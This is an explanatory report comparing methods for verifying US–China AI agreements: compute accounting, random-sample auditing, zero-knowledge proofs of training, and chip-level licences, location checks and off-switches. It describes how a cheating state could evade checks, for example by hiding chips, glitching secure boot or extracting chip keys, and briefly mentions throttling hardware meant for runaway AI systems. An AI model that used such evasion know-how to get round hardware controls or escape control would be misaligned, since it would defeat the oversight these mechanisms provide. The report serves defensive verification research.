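# Cryptographic, hardware and institutional approaches to verifying AI agreements: where research money should go

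## What has to be checked, and why it is difficult

In arms control, verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors randomly check its missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. Researchers have begun to ask how similar checks could work for artificial intelligence (AI). If the United States and China agreed to limit how they build or use their most powerful AI systems, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and neither currently has a dependable way to get it.

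No such agreement exists. After their summit in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep discussing advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, analysts did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive AI governance. But some verification equipment may take years to develop, so anyone who wants it ready has to fund it before governments ask for it. Money and skilled people are scarce, and which methods should get them first depends on what a verifier would have to establish.

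Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, explained why competitors might want such checks. If researchers discover how to make AI systems safer at every level of performance, developers in a race can use the discovery to push performance further and give up some of the added safety, unless they can be sure that their rivals will hold back too. Trager also distinguished this kind of checking from the verification that computer scientists ordinarily practise, in which engineers test a system under their own control. When someone else controls the system and only signals that it has the right properties, the checker faces all the technical difficulties of ordinary testing and must also decide whether to trust the signal.

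In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party whose computing is being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Within one country these might be a company and its regulator. Between countries the parties are more hostile. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and wants to break the rules undetected, and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the prover's models, code and data. Any equipment between them has to resist attacks from both.

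### Three claims

Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. Its result is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together.

A prover might claim that a cluster runs inference but no training, that the model now in use is the one evaluators tested for dangerous abilities, or that a training run stayed under a limit on computing. Engineers count this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

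These claims need different evidence. To show that a model is the one the evaluators tested, the prover has to show that the two sets of weights match and that the answers users receive come from those weights. To confirm that a cluster did no training, the verifier needs an account of everything its chips did. To check a compute limit, the verifier also has to add up compute across runs, because a prover can split one large run into pieces that each look harmless. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential design for such monitoring, pointed out that a government could make several firms each contribute a small part of their chips to a joint run, which an audit of any single firm would probably miss.

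Researchers disagree about how detailed the evidence has to be. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the computing that went into a model or the split between training and inference, reveal little about compliance with most of the rules that states might care about. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model, reasoning that a system able to catch forbidden uses would also catch forbidden training. If the agreement only limits compute, the verifier does not need this much detail.

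### Why computing is the thing to count

All three claims concern computing, because a developer's purpose is harder to check. Shavit observed that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is training a model for good or ill, since both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The hardware is hard to hide, because the largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months and few firms can make those chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

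Computing looks better suited to verification than the other resources that AI consumes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up so little space that anyone can conceal them. The paper therefore covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months.

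That limit leaves gaps. Shavit conceded that small training runs escape such a system, and that once someone has trained a dangerous model, copies of its weights can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching a given ability also takes less computing. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep any given ability out of reach forever, and see its role as monitoring the most advanced AI while others prepare defences. Another response is to check the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for doing this, only some of which concern the use of declared chips.

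### Known machines and hidden ones

The verifier has to establish both that the prover's declared computers did what the prover says they did and that no large undeclared computing capacity exists elsewhere. (Baker and colleagues divide the task slightly differently, counting a secret job on a known machine as undeclared use.) A prover who wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is less likely to catch it, so verification is about as strong as the weaker check.

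Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focus on known facilities and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company, but knowing the owner does not reveal which building the chips are in. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of the H100 chips Nvidia introduced in 2022, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the threshold for a violation were lowered, searching for hidden capacity would be the first part of verification to become unworkable.

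In their analysis, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement, if states tracked every new chip from the factory onwards.

### The inspector in the server room

Even if the prover lets an inspector into its data centre, the inspector can learn essentially nothing about what the computers are doing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. An inspector can count missiles by eye, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering schoolchildren's questions or training a model to design weapons.

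An inspector does better with instruments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an ordinary power meter can detect training hidden inside declared inference, at least when the chips train in step with one another. The strongest evasion found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more computing to bring the model to the same quality. Power readings are therefore useful evidence that a cluster does no training, but they don't help show that a model is the one the evaluators tested, because two models of the same size can draw power in much the same way.

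The prover cannot let the inspector read its data, because whoever copies the weights has the model, and a data centre's records also hold training methods, customers' messages and, in a military facility, state secrets. Baker and colleagues note that the prover can more easily disclose where its clusters are than what they run; the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear bases were. So the verifier has to learn whether the data complies with the rule, and nothing else about it.

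### Commitments and random samples

Most proposals begin with a commitment, in which the prover hands over the hash of a record to fix its content without showing it. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

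*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how this could work for a whole data centre. Devices on the cables hash all the traffic that enters and leaves. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the prover keeps the original traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed facility, which checks that it fits the hashes and that the declared computation produces the recorded output. The prover commits to the hashes before it knows which records the verifier will pick, so it cannot doctor only those.

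A prover can, however, commit to a false log as easily as to a true one. The hashes therefore have to come from equipment that the prover cannot secretly alter, and somebody has to rerun the sampled work or otherwise prove it correct.

Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the records is illicit and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

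A single draw misses with probability (1 − f), so n draws all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of workloads are illicit, 300 samples have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.01% are illicit, the verifier needs about 30,000 samples for the same confidence. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/f samples. The total number of records does not enter the formula, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, so a data centre that handles a billion requests needs no more samples than one that handles a million. Samples also accumulate over time. If 0.1% of workloads are illicit, a verifier who takes 500 samples a month has a 39% chance of catching at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within six months.

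The formula holds only if the verifier recognises every illicit record it draws. If it recognises only half of them, it needs twice as many samples. Because the formula counts records, a prover could also pack a great deal of forbidden work into a few very large ones, unless the verifier samples records in proportion to the computing time they used.

Shavit applied the same logic to chips, proposing that each chip occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. He estimated that catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, and the number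 of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips. But that number falls steeply as the forbidden run gets larger, so the method suits rules about the largest models.

### Deterrence and false alarms

No sampling scheme catches everything, and the case for accepting this rests on an idea from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) described a covert adversary as a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this fitted many commercial, political and diplomatic settings. Protection against an opponent who will do anything takes a lot of computation. Against a covert adversary, it is enough that any successful method of cheating carries a fixed minimum risk of discovery, which they called the deterrence factor. In their protocol, one party sends several scrambled copies of a computation and the other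 opens all but one to check them. Three copies gave a deterrence factor of one half, and ten gave about nine tenths.

Cankaya puts the resulting condition in a form that suits treaties. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating, a detection chance a little above 10% is enough to deter it. If it would gain more than it would lose, even certain detection won't deter it, and some governments may come to value a lead in AI that highly. The threat of detection also won't deter a state that has decided to break the agreement openly, though the verifier would at least have warning.

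Detecting a mismatch does not always prove that the prover cheated. If the prover cannot produce a record, or the record does not match its hash, the prover has clearly failed the check. A computation that gives a different result on the second run is much harder to judge, because the prover may have lied about it, a bit may have flipped in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. If the prover can pass off the mismatch as a malfunction, detection deters cheating less. With a 95% chance of detection and accusations upheld one time in five, a prover that cheats has only a 19% chance of being successfully accused.

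The sampling formula also applies to honest errors. If one innocent record in 10,000 fails its check, a verifier who draws 30,000 samples has a 95% chance of finding at least one false alarm, the same as the chance of finding a real violation of that size. For this reason, Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling may struggle to distinguish small violations from noise. More samples help only if the verifier already knows the usual error rate. Measuring that rate takes long testing in peacetime, which any research budget should include.

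Responding to a mismatch is partly a diplomatic problem. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from requests for clarification to focused investigations, then more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. The agreement will fail if the verifier treats every fault as a breach, but excusing every fault invites cheating.

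Several kinds of methods could supply the evidence. Cryptographic proofs would let the prover demonstrate a statement about secret data mathematically. Mechanisms inside AI chips would report on what the chips do. Taps, sensors and recomputation could be added to existing data centres. Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services rely on people. Some researchers would fund several of these at once. Comparing them means asking how well each stands up to a determined state, what each side has to trust (such as a chip maker or an employee's loyalty), how soon it could be in place and how much it would cost. Cankaya's demanding standard for speed and cost is a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, at less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the price of the hardware it monitors.

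## The case for cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover could keep its weights, training data and code in its own data centre and send the verifier only a short file. The verifier would check the file on its own computer and learn, for instance, that a model the prover had committed to produced a given answer.

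Cryptographic proofs require the verifier to trust very little. A mechanism inside a chip is only as reliable as the firms that designed and made the chip, and an inspector can be deceived or bribed. A proof rests instead on cryptographic assumptions, as Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and anyone can check it, including a third state that trusts neither side. In their June 2026 blueprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang apply this point to treaties. They argue that a handful of vendors control the hardware that other methods depend on, and that rival states cannot rest an agreement on one firm's supply chain. The verifier still has to trust the proof software, and researchers have found flaws in deployed proof systems, but both sides can read and test that software without giving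 up any secrets.

### From a computation to a proof

Suppose a prover wants to show that its model gave a certain answer to a certain question. The model works in layers, each of which multiplies grids of numbers, called matrices, and then applies a simple function to the results. The prover turns this computation into a proof in four steps.

First, the prover commits to the weights and the other data. An ordinary hash can commit to a file, but checking a single number then requires the whole file. Proof systems therefore often use a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the data in small blocks, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a number belongs to the committed data, the prover supplies the block containing it and one hash from each level of the tree. With a billion blocks, that takes about 30 hashes.

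Second, the prover rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at some prime, as hours wrap around on a clock. If the prime is 7, then 5 × 3 = 1, because 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. Nothing is rounded, so every equation either holds exactly or fails. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed beforehand.

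Third, the verifier tests the equations with random challenges, because checking all of them would take as long as the original computation. Freivalds' algorithm shows why a random test can be so much cheaper. Suppose the prover claims that C = A × B, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Redoing the multiplication takes about n³ steps. Instead, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether

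A(Br) = Cr

which takes about 3n² steps. If any entry of C is wrong, the check catches it unless r happens to hide the error, and the chance of that is at most one in the size of the field. Many recent systems use a field of about two billion numbers. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the test needs about 5,000 times fewer steps than redoing the work.

In a real proof the verifier does not hold the matrices, so most systems for large models use a related method called sumcheck. It checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds of random questions and answers, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The last round leaves a claim about the value at a single point, which the prover proves by opening its commitment there. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that its answers reveal nothing about the data.

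Finally, the prover puts the whole proof into one file. It can do without a live verifier by deriving each challenge from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so it cannot predict the challenges. Xia and colleagues list a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion weights.

### Why AI chips fit badly

AI chips store most numbers in floating-point formats that keep only a few digits, and they round after almost every operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

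Rounding breaks Freivalds' test, the shortcut that makes proofs practical. The two sides of the test's equation add the same numbers in different orders, so they round differently and the test rejects correct work. Earlier systems avoided the problem by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the converted computation, which differs slightly from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the verifier wants to know whether one particular sequence of operations took place on the prover's chips.

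The conversion also makes poor use of AI chips. A finite-field number takes 31 to 256 bits, while the chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, and Xia and colleagues note that proof software did not use the chips' fastest circuits until very recently. Proofs also take a lot of memory because they must account for every intermediate result. The software that Xia and colleagues describe allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total to prove one step of light retraining on a model with 7 billion weights, handling one layer at a time so that the job fits on a single chip.

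### What proofs have cost so far

Proofs of inference have become much faster to produce. ZKML, a system from 2024, needed about an hour to prove one run of a version of GPT-2, a small language model, with 81 million weights. Later that year, zkLLM took less than 15 minutes for a model 160 times larger, reading 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The newest claim comes from a company called Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip. Xia and colleagues list this result but warn that it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review. If others can reproduce it, spot-checking a mid-sized model's answers would already be practical.

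Training is harder to prove than inference. It is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts its complexity orders of magnitude above that of inference. Each training step has a forward pass, which produces an answer, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every weight. Haochen Sun and Hongyang Zhang presented *zkDL* (2023) as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. It took under a second to prove each step on a network with 10 million weights, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes per step on a network of the same size. Because reported times differ so much, they are a poor way to compare systems.

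VeriLoRA (2026) handled models with 13 billion weights by proving only a light form of retraining, which changes a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Each step took two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training a model from scratch changes all the weights, over many thousands of steps.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves how well the finished model scores on test texts, without proving any of the training steps. The auditor chooses the texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. Proving time does not depend on how long training lasted. The reported times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These figures are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on artificial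 data. The paper does not time a complete proof.

| System | Year | What it proves | Weights in the model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | One run of a finished model | 81 million | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | 2024 | One run of a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| Kaizen | 2024 | One training step | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One step of light retraining | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
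| zkLLMPoT | 2026 | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds, summed from parts |

Under an agreement, a proof of this kind could support the claim that a particular model passed a particular test. It gives no evidence about how much computing went into the model, so it would not help to enforce a limit on training. Its value also depends on the test, because a developer that trained its model to fail questions about weapons could obtain a valid proof of the low score.

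To check a compute limit, the verifier needs evidence about the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an older estimate, from Baker and colleagues, that cryptographic proof has an overhead of about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual economic output.

To be affordable, a proof of training has to cover only a sample of the steps and only a sample of the work within each of those steps. If the run has 100,000 steps, each costs about $1,000 to perform and $500 million to prove, so proving a single step in full would cost five times as much as the whole run.

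### A blueprint for sampled proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the high estimates reflect how earlier systems worked, and that a different design could cut the trainer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024, with an assumed training budget of $100 million. The design covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

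Before the run starts, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the training data, the starting weights and a detailed specification of the training procedure. The specification stays secret. The verifier then picks random items from the committed data, and the trainer performs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. The hash alone would not show that any training followed the specification.

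During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. The trainer publishes the hashes in a chain, where each entry depends on the one before, so it cannot change an old entry without detection. The trainer also stores the weights from the last 100 steps, which total 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a cluster of this size.

At the same time, network taps hash the traffic between servers. The trainer produces all the other hashes itself and could invent them, so the taps give the verifier an outside record to check them against.

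The verifier can then challenge any step by naming a set of intermediate results and picking 4,605 random positions in it. The trainer reruns that part of the step on its own chips and feeds the numbers into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The program is a public checker, the same for every model. It confirms that the numbers match the published hashes and that each sampled result follows from its inputs.

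The checker also checks rounding. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are whole numbers, and tests them against equations that describe the chip's rounding rule. The proof therefore covers the arithmetic the chip actually performed. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, which is practical for the trainer only because the checker looks at so few of these operations.

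The number 4,605 comes from the sampling formula. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that every sample misses them is 0.99^4,605, or about 1 in 10^20. The protection weakens quickly when fewer entries are wrong. The samples miss every error about 1% of the time if one entry in 1,000 is wrong, and about 63% of the time if one in 10,000 is wrong. Nobody has yet worked out how small a change could still be useful to a cheat, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem.

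For a limit on computing this matters less, because a trainer that wants to exceed the limit has to change something large. If it used a bigger model than it declared, the weights would not fit the committed shape. If it ran extra steps, the taps would count them. If it trained on twice the declared data, about half the steps would use items outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have about a 99% chance of catching this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs for a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for the whole run. A broader mix of challenges would cost about $326,000, or a third of one per cent of the training budget.

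Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. If the step cost $1,000, the overhead would be 14 times, compared with 500,000 times.

Most of the 2% to 10% overhead comes from making training reproducible, not from cryptography. The trainer's rerun has to match the original numbers to the last bit, so the chips must add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown on a model with 7 billion weights running on eight chips. It was 1.6% when the model read 2,048 tokens at a time and 8.2% at 8,192 tokens. The rest of the total is an estimate, including 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing. Nobody has run the whole system at any scale, and the measurements come from a model almost 60 times smaller than the one in the example.

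### What the blueprint leaves out

The riskiest gap is the backward pass. No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a target of one million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and say that the protocol will need a new design if the attempt hits a fundamental obstacle. This is a good experiment to fund first because it is small and a failure would save the cost of the later stages.

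The blueprint also does not yet cover some of the most important kinds of training. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the model selects them as it runs, so the trainer cannot specify the whole calculation in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of its training data does not exist when the run begins. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch extensions for both. For example, the trainer could hash the choice of sub-networks at each step, or commit to the random seeds behind the model's attempts so that the trainer can replay them. Training spread over several data centres also needs further work, because different organisations may control the links between them.

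Another gap is that the taps capture traffic between servers but not within them, where chips exchange data over their own fast connections. The proposed remedy is to have a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip, report on that traffic. Current chips cannot do this at the required speed. Even if they could, the verifier would again have to trust the chip maker, which proofs were supposed to avoid.

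Even between servers, the design depends on a physical device. The strongest version uses a tap that the verifier owns. A weaker version, which trainers could adopt sooner, uses programmable network cards and relies on the vendor's hardware and software. In both versions, someone has to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the computation, which is difficult because Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for those bytes. Faulty hardware makes this harder, because a run of this size would produce roughly 100 to 1,000 unreported bit flips, and a cheat could try to hide changes among them.

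A verifier with reliable taps could check samples without proofs by recomputing them in a sealed facility, as Cankaya and colleagues propose. The advantage of a proof is that the weights and training methods never leave the prover's own machines. Proofs would add much less if rival states could agree on a facility that both would trust with their secrets.

Fixed-order arithmetic and a standard way to read the traffic would help recomputation as much as proofs, so money spent on them is fairly safe even if proofs never become practical. Specialised hardware for proving is a less certain investment. Blockchain companies have paid for much of the progress in general proof systems, but of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on machine learning, all on image networks. Training models in whole-number arithmetic could help more, because Freivalds' test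 would then work directly, but no leading developer does all its pre-training that way.

### Machines that no proof covers

A proof covers only the computation that the prover declares. A state could train a permitted model in one data centre, provide valid proofs for every step, and train a forbidden model in another building. The verifier cannot ask for a proof that the second building does not exist, because that would require committed data about every computer in the country, and the prover decides what to commit.

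A smaller version of the problem arises in data centres the verifier knows about. A proof that a cluster carried out its declared run does not show that the cluster did nothing else. The blueprint's taps might reveal a second job if it sent data between servers, but they would not detect a job small enough to run on a single server. To rule out larger undeclared jobs, the verifier also needs to know how much work the chips could have done in that time and check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Power meters can help.

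Better mathematics will not help find hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose finding them by other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, inspecting suspect sites, interviewing staff and gathering intelligence. Halving the computation that proofs require does little for an agreement if a state can hide a few thousand chips.

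## The case for mechanisms built into AI chips

On-chip mechanisms are functions inside an AI chip or its package that report on or limit what the chip does. With these mechanisms, a state would gain less by hiding chips from the verifier. For instance, a chip that needs a new licence every three months would stop working without one, whether it was in a declared building or a secret one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for mechanisms built into AI chips. Ideally, a neutral inspector would see everything and tell rival states only whether each side had complied, but no institution is trusted enough by both sides. Petrie and colleagues propose giving this job to a small, openly designed device beside every AI chip. Because so few firms make the chips that frontier developers need, changing a handful of designs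 would eventually cover most of the relevant computing. The device could also enforce rules, while proofs and inspections can only reveal violations. Petrie and colleagues think enforcement matters most where deterrence fails, as with terrorists who do not care about punishment or states strong enough to withstand it.

Supporters also argue that hardware mechanisms need far less computation than cryptographic proofs. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple accept that zero-knowledge proofs could in theory establish some of the same claims, but consider them far too computationally demanding for AI. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimated that encrypting all the data an H100 chip sends over its fast links to neighbouring chips would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power,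 and encrypting the traffic bound for the wider network about 0.5%. These rough estimates leave out the checking itself, but they are tiny compared with the computation needed to prove every step of a training run.

### Signed firmware and protected memory

On-chip mechanisms mostly rely on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

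With secure boot, a chip starts its firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, only if it carries the manufacturer's signature, so the owner cannot simply load a version with the checks removed. Someone with physical access to the chip may still be able to do so by disturbing the power supply at the instant of the signature check, so that a false signature passes.

Remote attestation lets a distant verifier check which firmware and software a device is running. Nvidia fuses a private key into each H100 during manufacturing, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms. In a typical exchange, the verifier sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing that number and a hash of its software. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old message. The verifier checks the signature against the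 manufacturer's list of genuine chips, then compares the hash with the hash of the approved software.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps code and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot normally read, and uses attestation to show what is running there. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are using TEEs to build records of AI training. Keys in the processors sign a record of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

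This is weak evidence between hostile states. The developer can run other software outside the TEE, so the signed record shows only what happened inside it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early version covered a single server, while frontier training uses thousands of chips. Nvidia also did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the TEEs on ordinary processors.

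### Licences, location checks and off-switches

Chip makers could add an expiring licence through firmware. The chip would count the time or the operations since its last licence and slow down or stop when the allowance ran out. Ansari describes a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, and compares it to a product through which Intel already charges customers to unlock features. The chip does not need an internet connection, because licences can be delivered by any route, including on a storage device carried into the building.

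How well this works depends on what the chip counts and how long each licence lasts. A chip that counts operations rather than time would let its owner save up computing by leaving it idle. Short licences let an authority react quickly, but they give operators more work and make a slow or hostile authority more harmful.

A location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is less than 600 kilometres away. The owner can delay replies to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

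Built-in mechanisms are needed because chips are easier to trace when they are sold than afterwards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under falsified shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025. A location check would have made these chips conspicuous, unless the smugglers had extracted the chips' keys and used them to answer the check from somewhere else.

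A licence check in one piece of firmware gives attackers one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own check:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
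3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits and, if it is valid, raises its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block permits. At zero, the block stops performing some small task that the chip cannot do without, such as steering data to the left or the right.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In the main design the blocks hold only public keys, so scanning them reveals nothing useful. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and attempts to infer secrets from power use. But blocks twice the size would still take up only about 1% of the chip.

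Chips could also slow down by degrees. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an older Nvidia chip, the A100, running language-model calculations with parts of its memory system restricted. Limiting some parts to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed cut performance by up to 80%. The researchers had runaway AI systems in mind and assumed that nobody could alter the circuits, which a verifier facing a hostile state could not assume.

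### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would combine these functions in one system that its overseers could update. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip, and a secure enclosure, which protects both the chip and the processor from tampering.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip, so it can observe the traffic without relying on the chip's maker. It encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which lets it control which chips work together as a cluster. It also signs statements about the work. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card, which connects each server to the others, partly because a third party could make the card.

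The protection the enclosure needs depends on the agreement. If the aim is only to verify past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough. Seals, locks and cameras would not stop a state from opening a server, but they would make it hard to open thousands without leaving traces, which should deter a covert adversary. If the agreement restricts what states can do in future, traces will not stop a state that breaks it openly, so the enclosure has to respond to tampering before an attacker can bypass the rules.

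A tamper-responding enclosure might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, and a battery to keep the sensors working. If the sensors detected tampering, the system would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it. Companies already sell enclosures like this for small cryptographic processors, and four devices hold the highest certification. Petrie and Aarne still expect that states could break even the best of them. AI chips are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists removing that heat without weakening the enclosure as an open research problem.

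Dalrymple originally imagined a device that would apply an agreed set of rules by itself and report nothing to any authority. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not do this. Nobody could justify such complete trust in a new technology, and some rules depend on facts that a chip cannot observe. For example, a search for security flaws involves much the same computation whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. A FlexHEG would therefore do little by itself against forbidden uses of an approved model.

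### From a chip's counter to a treaty claim

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, and a developer wants to show that a model stayed below the limit. Petrie and Aarne sketched how the guarantee processors could work together to show this.

Before the run, the operator switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor generates a new identification number and starts a count at zero. During the run, it counts the operations on its chip using the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to it or its power use.

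Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that has contributed to that data, with a count for each. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher of the two counts for any chip already listed.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

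A developer could try to cheat by training up to the limit, saving the weights, and loading them into a new run as if they were ordinary data. The guarantee processors would therefore hash everything that enters from outside. Any large amount of data would need either an auditor's statement that the data is genuine or proof that it existed some months earlier. With a three-month delay, a developer that wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP in permitted steps would spend more than two years waiting.

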